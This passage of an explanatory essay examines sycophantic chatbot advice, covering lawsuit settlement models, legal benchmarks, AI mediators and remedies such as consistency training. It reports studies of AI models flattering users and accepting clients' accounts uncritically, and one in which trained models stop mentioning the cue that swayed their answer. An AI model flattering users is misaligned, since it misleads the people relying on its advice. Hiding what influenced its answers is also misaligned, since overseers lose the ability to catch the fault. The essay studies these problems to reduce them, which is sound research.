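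All the experiments were short, with conversations lasting three minutes in one case and eight exchanges in another, and the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who use AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings (0.26 standard deviations) than people who use it less (0.10). That counts against the idea that habitual users are easier to flatter, but it can't show what happens when a product has stored a user's grievances for a year and repeats them whenever the subject comes up.

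### From leanings to groups

Social groups may differ in how many of their members lean up or down. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another lean towards an option, as in the earlier example of two political camps. If the groups differ only in their leanings, their average choices would be $0.4 \times 1.03 = 0.41$ standard deviations apart without a chatbot and $0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.32$ apart after a talk with the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence therefore suggests that two such groups would end up slightly closer together if both consulted a chatbot of this kind.

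They warn that this may not hold for subjects tied to people's identity. The nearest evidence is on political attitudes. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), people discussed four highly polarised issues with chatbots. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect, while chatbots explicitly instructed to flatter or to challenge sometimes shifted attitudes. If so, the extremity in the title came from chatbots built to flatter, which is consistent with the other experiments. Attitudes are also further from action than intentions are, so the result is only weak evidence about whether two camps would vote or protest differently.

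The messages in the imagined conflicts give a rough idea of what could happen if both people in a quarrel consulted a chatbot. If each apologises half the time, independently of the other, neither apologises in 25% of conflicts. That falls to 6% if each apologises 75% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because the alternative to ordinary advice is not outright condemnation. All of these participants also played the person whom Reddit had blamed, so the experiment did not include the other party, who might reasonably be waiting for an apology.

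## Disputes in which both sides consult an AI

Some disputes become lawsuits, which people usually settle before trial. According to *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), only about 5% of disputes that entered the US courts in the 1990s went to trial. Whether the two sides can settle depends partly on what each expects a judge to decide. If a chatbot encourages both sides to expect a win, it could prevent a settlement that would have left both better off.

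### When a deal is possible

In the standard economic model, a plaintiff who wins at trial receives an award $J$, and each side pays its own legal costs, $c_P$ for the plaintiff and $c_D$ for the defendant. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at $p_P$, and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at $p_D$. The plaintiff will accept any payment of at least $p_P J - c_P$, and the defendant will pay up to $p_D J + c_D$. A deal is therefore possible only if

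$$(p_P - p_D)\,J \le c_P + c_D.$$

In other words, the gap between the two expected awards can't be larger than the combined legal costs. The table shows the calculation for a claim of $100,000 with costs of $10,000 on each side.

| Who has an encouraging adviser | Plaintiff's chance, according to plaintiff / defendant | Plaintiff accepts | Defendant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% / 50% | $40,000 or more | up to $60,000 |
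| Plaintiff only | 65% / 50% | $55,000 or more | up to $60,000 |
| Both | 65% / 35% | $55,000 or more | up to $45,000 |

When each side's AI adviser overstates that side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, no settlement is acceptable to both. The two sides go to trial and spend $20,000 that they would have saved by settling.

If only the plaintiff has an encouraging adviser, a deal is still possible, and splitting the difference now gives the plaintiff $57,500 instead of $50,000. Each side can therefore gain from overconfidence, provided the other side doesn't have the same kind of adviser.

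An adviser who gives both sides the same wrong forecast doesn't prevent a deal. If both believe the plaintiff has a 65% chance, they can settle anywhere between $55,000 and $75,000, though the defendant will overpay. Random variation in the forecasts prevents some deals, but far fewer than a lean towards the user does. If a chatbot's estimates averaged 50% for both sides, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between them would be too wide for a deal in about 8% of disputes. With the same variation and a 15-point lean towards each user, it would be too wide in about 76%.

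The limit also depends on legal costs. In this example, where each side pays its own costs, the two sides' estimates can differ by up to 20 points. Under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, the limit is about 17 points, because each side expects the other to pay. If a chatbot drafts the plaintiff's documents and cuts their costs from $10,000 to $1,000, the limit when each side pays its own costs falls to 11 points. Cheaper drafting can therefore make deals harder to reach even without flattery, although a trial then also wastes less money.

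### Overconfidence without a chatbot

People overrate their own side of a dispute even without AI, a tendency psychologists call self-serving bias. In experiments by Babcock, Loewenstein and others, people playing plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as those predicted by people playing defendants, although both groups had read the same documents.

In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted how much a judge who had read them had awarded. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. They made offers every five minutes, and each side paid $5,000 in fictional legal fees whenever the offers did not meet. If they never agreed, the defendant had to pay the judge's award of $30,560. The results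 counted towards the students' grades.

The plaintiff's prediction was on average $6,562 higher than the defendant's in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 higher in the ten that didn't. The researchers had asked a random half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
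| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The list narrowed the gap and nearly eliminated failures, which supports the idea that inflated expectations prevent deals. Thinking about weaknesses may also have made people more willing to compromise, because among pairs who made the list, those with a wider gap did not take longer to settle. Some people may also have guessed what the researchers wanted and acted on it.

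The results also show that meeting the model's condition doesn't guarantee a deal, since real negotiators can lose one by holding out for a better share. The pairs that failed to settle could have saved about $50,000 in fees by settling at the first offer, which is more than the average gap between their predictions.

In an earlier experiment, telling people about self-serving bias had no effect. They expected it in their opponent but thought they were immune. A chatbot's general warning that it has heard only one side may be just as ineffective, but asking the user to name the three facts that most hurt their case might help.

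### Do models accept the client's story?

A chatbot consulted about a lawsuit usually has less information than the students did, because it hears only one party's account. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties to a conflict that they were not in the wrong, but those conflicts were everyday quarrels. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on legal disputes.

The study used 461 cases from published Chinese and US court opinions. For each case, legal experts wrote down the facts as the client believed them and as the court found them. On average, about 69% of the facts in a case were in dispute. One model played the client and was given only the client's version of the facts. The model being tested could question this client for up to ten turns before writing a memo on the case. Three judge models scored the result, and human experts who reviewed a sample of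 their decisions agreed with 95.5% of them.

GPT-5.5, the best performer, picked up 83.7% of the facts but handled only 58.3% correctly. Correct handling could mean correcting the client's version or noting that the client couldn't prove it. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures were 80.5% and 44.1%. The researchers treat a wide gap between the two figures as a sign of legal sycophancy, in which a model takes the client's story as its starting point and uses its legal knowledge to support it.

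One simulated client believed that an employer owed them performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 picked up 95% of the facts and invented nothing, but handled only 10% correctly. It accepted the client's theory of underpaid wages without first checking whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus, which is presumably where a lawyer for the employer would have started.

This is good evidence that models often fail to test a client's account, but weaker evidence of a lean. A model that got employment law wrong could make the same mistakes for either party. A two-sided test like the one in *ELEPHANT* could separate the two explanations, but *DLawBench* has only one client per case. It also doesn't collect estimates of the probability of winning, so it can't show whether a realistic lean is closer to 2 points or 15.

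Models also gave worse advice to clients who deferred to them or said little than to cooperative clients. Clients who challenged the model got almost as good advice as cooperative ones. If a forceful landlord and a hesitant tenant consulted the same chatbot, the tenant might therefore get worse advice, even if the chatbot was not biased toward either.

### Plaintiffs without lawyers

If chatbots make people overconfident about their claims, more weak cases might reach the courts. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards. The share was almost flat before the release, then rose faster and faster. The timing fits the spread of chatbots but doesn't prove they caused the rise.

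To look for AI use, Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from civil rights cases and a broad category of cases brought under other statutes. The method scores three features that other researchers have associated with AI-written text:

- sentences of similar length
- words that AI models use unusually often
- a varied vocabulary

It flags complaints whose average rank across the three features exceeds a cut-off based on complaints from before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI-written prose.

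The share of freely written complaints that scored high on all three features rose from 2.1% to 8.3%, much more than separate rises in each feature would produce. The flagged share also rose in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but this is weaker evidence because any two steadily rising series would do that.

This method can detect a change across thousands of complaints, but it can't identify who used a chatbot. Some people write in this style themselves, and others may take a chatbot's advice but write the complaint in their own words.

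The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 for the others. But among freely written complaints in cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. The difference in win rates was not statistically significant. Many recent cases are still open, so these figures may change.

Cohen-Sasson offers three possible explanations. Chatbots may make filings sound more professional without improving the argument, cheaper drafting may bring weaker cases to court, or sycophantic chatbots may convince people that weak claims are strong. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include what any chatbot told a plaintiff. They also provide little evidence about settlement. The dismissal figures exclude cases that settled, and the study did not measure whether defendants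 used AI.

### What lawyers report

Attorneys quoted in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* say that AI has made cases harder to resolve, partly by giving clients unrealistic expectations. The UK employment law firm didlaw, in *AI Will Inflate Your Legal Fees* (2026), complains that AI misinforms clients about the merits and value of their claims. In the settlement model, these are errors in $p$ and $J$, and either can block a deal. Sally Powell, a family lawyer quoted in Solicitors Journal's *AI impacts legal disputes during divorce*, describes clients who arrive believing they are "definitely entitled" to certain assets because of something AI told them.

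A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times describes a business owner who was taking less money out of his company and asked a chatbot whether a judge would reduce his spousal support payments. The chatbot told him he would win easily and never asked for his financial records. He persuaded a lawyer to follow the chatbot's strategy, and about a year later the judge ruled against him. His next law firm hired an accountant, who found evidence that the first filing had left out, and a judge has now suspended the payments. The chatbot may have been right that he had a case, but the case was harder to prove than it had suggested.

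The same report cites a survey in which 80% of 133 lawyers at one US family law firm said clients had sent them material the lawyers believed came from AI. The survey suggests that many clients consult chatbots, but it doesn't show that the advice prevents settlements. In one of the report's examples, a father sent the court a series of filings that the other parent's lawyer thought were AI-written, and the parents eventually settled.

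HCR Law's *Can I Use AI To Help With My Dispute?* (2026) comes closest to describing the effect of both sides using AI. It warns that if both parties rely on AI, they may become more entrenched and move further apart. This is a law firm's prediction, and the piece gives no example of such a dispute.

These accounts are plausible, but they come from lawyers, who could lose business to chatbots. Lawyers are also unlikely to meet someone who accepted a fair offer on a chatbot's advice and never needed a lawyer. And clients had inflated expectations long before ChatGPT, as Babcock and colleagues showed with students, so lawyers can't easily tell how much a chatbot added.

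None of these studies or lawyers observed both sides of the same dispute consulting a chatbot. Researchers could do this with the motorcycle case. They could give both sides the same documents, let each side in some pairs consult a chatbot separately, and compare those pairs' predictions and settlements with those of pairs without one.

### Forecasts that bring the sides together

Such an experiment might find that chatbots help. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings, probably by giving them reasons against the option they favoured. Listing the weaknesses in one's own case works in a similar way. A chatbot that volunteered those weaknesses could bring a plaintiff's and a defendant's expectations closer, even if most of its points supported the user.

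A forecast that both sides trusted could do more to prevent a trial. In *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, Gans (2024) models an AI that predicts the outcome of a trial perfectly. If the forecast favours the plaintiff in the deadlocked example, the defendant will settle for the full $100,000, and if it doesn't, the plaintiff will drop the case. The plaintiff puts the chance of a favourable forecast at 65%, so the forecast offers an expected $65,000, compared with $55,000 from going to trial. The plaintiff would therefore pay up to $10,000 for it. The defendant, who sees a 65% chance of being proved right, would pay the same. One of them must be wrong, but either way they avoid a trial.

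Only one side needs to buy the forecast. The buyer will show the other side a favorable forecast and keep quiet about an unfavorable one. But if the other side knows about the purchase, it can infer from the buyer's silence that the forecast was unfavorable.

This reasoning requires a forecast that the other side can verify. A chatbot user can reword a question until the answer is encouraging and then show only that answer. The opponent doesn't know how many attempts it took, so showing or withholding an answer reveals little. Specialised services such as Blue J Legal, which sells predictions of how courts will decide tax questions, come closer to the model, but none is perfect. Gans expects the main results to hold for imperfect forecasts but doesn't work that case out, and the paper has no data on real disputes.

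### One AI that hears both sides

Both parties can also talk to the same AI. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, played by GPT-4o, claimed to have received the wrong jersey, and each side had posted a negative review of the other. Each pair had no mediator, a human mediator, or an AI mediator based on GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 mini.

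Before the conversation, each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the two reviews and an apology. The researchers gave the AI buyer its own set of points. The table shows the values for two of the issues.

| | Worth to the buyer | Average worth to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Getting or avoiding a full refund | 57 | 39 |
| Keeping or removing the buyer's review | 14 | 30 |

If the buyer gets the refund and the seller gets the review removed, they score a combined 87 points on these issues. The opposite arrangement gives them 53, and walking away gives both sides nothing. A mediator who suggests the right trade can therefore make a deal more valuable, even if neither side changes its mind about who was at fault.

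Both kinds of mediator could see the two sides' points and could speak after every message. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of these opportunities, and the human mediators did so at 7%. In the printed examples, the AI's suggestions were also more specific. In one, it proposed that the buyer either keep the jersey and get a partial refund or return it for a full refund, with both sides updating their reviews. A human mediator said only that both sides would have to compromise.

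Sellers also expressed less negative emotion, as rated by a model, after the AI mediator's messages. The effect on the outcome is less certain. When the two sides' priorities left more room for trades, pairs with the AI mediator tended to reach agreements with a higher combined score than pairs with a human one, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.056$). Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. With 50 to 59 disputes in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

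The human mediators were online workers with no required training, so the results don't show how the AI would compare with professionals. The buyer was also an AI, and two angry people might respond differently. The mediators in this experiment received both sides' priorities from the start, while a real mediator would have to persuade each side to reveal them.

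## Ways to make advice more consistent, and their costs

A chatbot usually gets only one side of a dispute, because most people consult it alone. To make its advice consistent, developers have to change the model, the text it receives, or the rules they train it to follow.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Testers use matched pairs to find inconsistency, and consistency training uses them to remove it. The simplest version has three steps:

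1. The developer gives the model a neutral prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and records its answer.
2. The developer adds a cue that shouldn't matter, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. The developer trains the model to give its first answer to the prompt with the cue as well.

The developer does this for thousands of questions. The model supplies the target, so the developer doesn't need an answer key, and that would be useful for personal advice. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an earlier remedy, which trained models on invented examples. It worked best once the researchers had removed claims whose truth the model didn't know.

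*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on five Google models. It also tested a variant that trains the model's internal activity, instead of its answer, to match what the neutral prompt produces. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | Trained to match answers | Trained to match internal activity |
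|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Matching answers improved the four Gemma models by 10 to 13 points and Gemini, which had less room to improve, by 3. Accuracy on the same questions without a cue changed by less than two points. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 instead of its own, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

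These were exam questions, so the user's preference was irrelevant. When a user describes a quarrel, their view is mixed with the facts, which makes a neutral version much harder to write. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text might learn to ignore too much. They found little sign of this in the sycophancy experiments, but they did not test whether a trained model still accounts for details such as an allergy mentioned in passing.

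### When the neutral answer is already bad

Consistency training extends a model's answer to a neutral prompt to other versions of that prompt, so it can also spread any fault in that answer. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, showed this with models they had deliberately made sycophantic. They trained the models on maths problems in which the user was always right and the model confirmed it, then tested them with users who were wrong. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. Matching answers across prompts raised the sycophancy rate by 10 points on average, although the direction varied between runs, and matching internal activity raised it by 18.8 points.

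This is compatible with the Google result. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly sound, while Africa and Mani's models often flattered users even without the cue. The increase in sycophancy was also concentrated in models without preference training. In those versions of Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average, compared with a change of −0.2 in the versions trained to follow instructions. Preference training can make a model flatter people, but here it seems to have prevented a larger increase in sycophancy. Since consumer chatbots have all had such training, the 19.8-point rise is probably a poor guide to how they would behave. A developer would still want to check the answers to neutral prompts first.

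### Hiding the cue instead of ignoring it

A model trained to reproduce its neutral answer word for word also learns not to mention the cue, sometimes even when the cue still affects its answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that when a cue switched a trained model to the wrong answer, the model was much less likely to mention the cue than before training. This makes the fault harder to catch, because a user who reads "since you're leaning towards the startup", or a developer who finds it in the model's written reasoning, can discount what follows.

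Their alternative leaves the wording free and matches only how often the model gives a particular answer. For each question, they draw 128 responses with the cue and 128 without. Let $p_c$ be the share that follow the cue's suggestion when the cue is present, and $p_n$ the share that give the same answer when it is absent. Each response to the prompt with the cue then earns the reward

$$-(p_c - p_n)(T - p_c),$$

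where $T$ is 1 if the response follows the suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response that follows the suggestion earns $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and one that doesn't earns $-0.35 \times (-0.4) = 0.14$. Training pushes the 40% down until it reaches 5%, where the reward is zero for everything. This is almost exactly the definition of consistency used from the start.

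For kinds of cue not used in training, rate matching reduced switching about as much as the standard method in Llama 3.1 8B, and more than the standard method in GPT OSS 20B, where the standard method produced no clear improvement on average. Rate matching also mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention the cue, though not for the cue GPT OSS was trained on. Its drawback is computing time, since every question needs 256 responses.

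Rate matching could also work where no version of the prompt is neutral. For example, a question about salary has to come from somebody, so the answers to the versions with a man's name and a woman's name could both be moved towards their average. Imran and colleagues describe this option but do not test it, and the average might be the wrong salary.

Researchers can also try to remove sycophancy by steering, which means adding a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), models agreed with dubious claims 93% of the time when the prompt sounded like a casual chat with a friend, but 5% of the time when the prompt was neutral. With neutral prompts, where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove, steering cut agreement with well-established facts from 100% to 70%, so it had evidently weakened agreement in general.

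### Turning assertions into questions

Changing a prompt's wording is easier than changing the model. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), among other versions. They sent the questions and the rewrites to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to the questions scored near zero. Scores were higher for statements, higher still for beliefs and highest for convictions.

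The obvious remedy is to have a model turn the user's assertion into a question before answering. The table compares this with other instructions, with the researchers' estimates converted into odds. If half the replies would otherwise score above a given level, dividing the odds by 5.4 reduces that share to about 16%.

| Instruction | Odds of a higher sycophancy score divided by |
|---|---|
| Restate "I believe" as "the user believes" | 1.3 |
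| Answer without being sycophantic | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| Restate the assertion as a question, then answer it | 2.6 |
| Have a separate model restate it, and answer only the question | 5.4 |

The last version probably works best because the model that answers isn't shown how sure the user was. Most scores were already low, with a median of 1, so these instructions often remove mild flattery rather than serious errors.

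The finding about certainty conflicts with Parikh's, in which models agreed more often with users who ended with "maybe?" than with those who ended with "right?". Parikh counted one-word answers, while Dubois and colleagues also scored tone and flattery in replies of 150 to 200 words, so a model could be warmer towards the confident user and still agree more often with the hesitant one. Neither study shows whether tone or agreement matters more to people who act on the advice.

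Turning an assertion into a question also doesn't guarantee that two people get the same answer. If one partner is convinced the couple should rent and the other is convinced they should buy, their assertions become "Should we rent?" and "Should we buy?" Parikh found that models often say yes to both. A rewrite that named both options would give the model the same question from each partner, which is closer to what consistency requires. Dubois and colleagues did not test this kind of rewrite.

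Rewriting a user's statement as a question can remove information the chatbot needs. If "I am convinced that I should stop taking my medication" becomes "Should I stop taking my medication?", the chatbot loses a sign that the user may be about to stop. Dubois and colleagues raise this risk for medical and mental health questions in particular, and add that some users want reassurance and should perhaps get it.

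Writing prompts in the third person looks like a poor way to make advice about quarrels more consistent. It helped slightly in this experiment, where the prompts were single sentences of opinion. But when Cheng and colleagues rewrote whole conflicts in the third person, models cleared both parties more often. An earlier version of their research had already reported that some kinds of social flattery are hard to reduce through either prompting or further training.

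### Telling the model not to flatter

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is the easiest thing to try, but the results are erratic. In *SWAY* (2026), this instruction left some models unaffected and made others worse. Giving models worked examples of counterfactual reasoning, in which a model considers how it would answer if the user had assumed something else, brought measured sycophancy close to zero in most of them. But Claude Haiku overcorrected and leaned against users who sounded moderately or very committed to a view, which is also inconsistent.

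A study by Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti of the Georgia Institute of Technology, published in September 2026, had more success with instructions. According to the French technology site Clubic, they ran 1,280 simulated conversations with eight models, using 16 scenarios based on real patients with delusions. A system prompt that forbade the model to agree just to be pleasant reduced the confirmation of delusions by 73.8%. Adding an instruction to reread each reply for flattery before sending it raised the reduction to 77%, so the extra step removed only about an eighth of the remaining confirmations.

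Delusions may be an easy case for an instruction of this kind, because the model usually has enough information to see that something is wrong. It is harder to tell whether a tenant is owed a deposit. All the scenarios also involved false beliefs, so they couldn't show whether the instruction had simply made the models disbelieve people. A fuller test would include true beliefs as well, since a user who says that a neighbour is watching the house may be ill or may have a prying neighbour. De la Loza and Madisetti acknowledge that simulated conversations can't establish what would happen with patients.

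### What developers tell their models to keep fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents on how their models should behave that try to separate what may vary between users from what may not. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI says that the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. If the user states an opinion, the model may acknowledge it and sympathise, but should not change its position just to agree. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lets Claude adapt its tone and style while keeping its values constant. It rules out flattery, and asks for balance and restraint on contested political questions but plain statements where the evidence is clear.

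These rules fit the distinction between relevant facts and everything else fairly well, but they are least specific about the questions that are hardest to advise on. Neither company can list in advance which of a user's circumstances should change the answer to each question, so both leave that judgment to the model.

Both companies also test political answers with matched prompts. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing political sides, such as an essay in favour of each party's health policy. A Claude model graded whether the two replies were equally thorough and equally willing to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 94% of pairs and GPT-5 on 89%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than both. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, used about 500 prompts, with each question worded in five ways from strongly liberal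 to strongly conservative. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors.

The companies designed, ran and graded these tests themselves, and the models are now a year old. The tests also measure whether a model puts equal effort into the opposite essays that two people request, rather than whether it gives people consistent advice. A model would pass a test of this kind if it gave a landlord and a tenant equally thorough help with their opposing cases.

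### The case against uniform advice

Even if these remedies worked perfectly, a critic could object that people don't want or need the same advice. Some of the autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed found it affirming when a chatbot took their autism into account, and Luettgau and colleagues found that people were slightly more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had information about them. A developer worried about bias will be tempted to ignore every fact about a user whose relevance is doubtful, because a journalist can demonstrate an unequal answer more easily than a badly fitting one. Users whose needs differ from the average lose the most, since advice that ignores circumstances will usually suit the most common ones.

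Uniformity also turns individual mistakes into shared ones. Imagine someone who asks three advisers a yes-or-no question and follows the majority. If each adviser is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896,$$

or about 90% of the time. If all three always give the same answer, the second and third opinions are worthless and the figure stays at 80%. The same applies to friends who compare what the same chatbot told them. Agreement will reassure them, though it tells them nothing new.

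Chatbots already seem to give more similar answers than independent advisers would. Different models gave matching answers far more often than people did in Ballestero and colleagues' naming tasks, and all seven chatbots in the University of Georgia test gave retirees the same 4% rule. That rule may be sensible, but if it is wrong for the next 30 years of interest rates, all seven will have given the same bad advice. Greater consistency also does not necessarily reduce the number of questions a model always gets wrong. In Cicek and colleagues' test, the newer model was more consistent than the older one but was wrong every time on just as many questions.

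The objection is strongest for questions of value. Thoughtful people disagree, for example, about whether to move away from ageing parents for a better job, and they learn partly from watching one another choose differently. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users leaned the same way for everyone, it could reduce that variety even if none of its advice were bad. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) predicts a similar effect for relationship advice and supports the prediction with evidence about how models write.

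### Consistent by hedging

Van Nuenen gave each of four small models 11,565 posts from Reddit's r/relationship_advice, a forum where strangers advise people about their partners and vote on the replies. He gave the models no instructions and compared their replies with the top-voted comment on each post that met his criteria. In one post, a woman's husband monitors her phone and times her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

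To measure the difference, he counted words and phrases about leaving, such as "break up" or "walk away", and about staying, such as "work through" or "reconcile". The "leave ratio" is the number about leaving divided by the total for both groups. The last column covers the 153 posts on which at least 70% of the comments he counted used words or phrases about leaving.

| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, clearest posts |
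|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Van Nuenen concludes that the models recognise harm but hold back from recommending action, however clear the case. The table supports a weaker conclusion. All four models used more language about leaving in the clearest cases, by 14 to 20 points, so they did respond to the facts. The human figure rose by 29 points, but he had selected those posts because commenters used such words, so the wide gap is partly a result of the selection.

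Another of his comparisons avoids this problem. All four models independently classified the situation as harmful in 891 posts. Their average leave ratio on those posts was 0.39, compared with 0.28 on posts that none of them classified as harmful. Reddit's comments on the same 891 posts had a ratio of 0.64. The models' advice therefore changed rather little with how they classified the situation. The models also used the vocabulary of therapy on nearly every topic, even for a question about splitting the rent, while Reddit's commenters used it heavily on some topics and hardly at all on others.

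Reddit is a doubtful standard for advice. Its voting rewards certainty, its users hear only one side of the story, and leaving a controlling partner can be dangerous or unaffordable. Word counts also don't measure whether a reply recommends leaving. The models tested were inexpensive, and larger models may be more direct. The tested models also differed from one another. On a post about a demanding boyfriend, DeepSeek told the user to run, while GPT-4.1-nano gave a seven-part analysis before suggesting that the user reconsider the relationship.

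Even so, the study shows how a chatbot could pass every test of consistency without being much use. One that told everybody to communicate openly and consider counselling would give the same advice to men and women, to the confident and the hesitant, and to both halves of a couple. It would give it to the woman whose husband times her shopping, too. Consistency alone allows this. In the same notation as before, a useful adviser must also satisfy

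$$P(a \mid q, r, z) \neq P(a \mid q, r', z)$$

whenever $r$ and $r'$ differ in a way that ought to change the recommendation. Testers can check this with a second set of matched pairs, in which they add a threat, an allergy or a deadline and count how often the advice fails to change. A chatbot that hedges would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

Hedging can also be a form of flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues classify a reply as sycophantic if it uses "balanced" wording to signal agreement without quite stating it, or defers to the user's judgment where it should engage critically. They include false balance towards people outside the conversation, such as softening a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of those who reject it. The specific reasons given by Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot seem to have brought people's choices closer together, but vague advice won't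 do this if it leaves each person free to do what they had already planned.

### One rule, different advice

Consistency doesn't require identical advice, so much of the case against uniformity doesn't apply to it. A rule that allows for a penicillin allergy gives people different drugs, and a rule can allow for values too. If the rule is to recommend the job that best fits the user's stated priority, someone who asks for flexible hours and someone who asks for high pay will get different recommendations, and changing their names will make no difference. A rule can also involve chance, as in the examples of the two roads and the correlated equilibrium.

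This reply works well against the charge that consistent advice ignores relevant differences, but less well against the charge that views will narrow. Someone has to write the rule, and a rule about what counts as a good job already favours some ways of living over others. Asking users what they care about only partly solves this, since people often seek advice because they don't know what they care about.

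Requiring each chatbot to treat its own users alike does not prevent shared mistakes, because a bad rule applied consistently harms everyone it covers. At best, a mistake made the same way every time is easier to find than an intermittent one, and a developer who corrects it does so for all users at once. People can also keep some protection by getting a second opinion from a different source, since other sources don't have to give the same advice. That protection is weaker if rival products have learned the same mistakes.

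How well a rule works also depends on the facts the system is given. Training on matched pairs could not have supplied the word missing from one of the two headache messages, but a rule requiring the system to first ask when and how the pain started probably would have prompted the user to provide that information.
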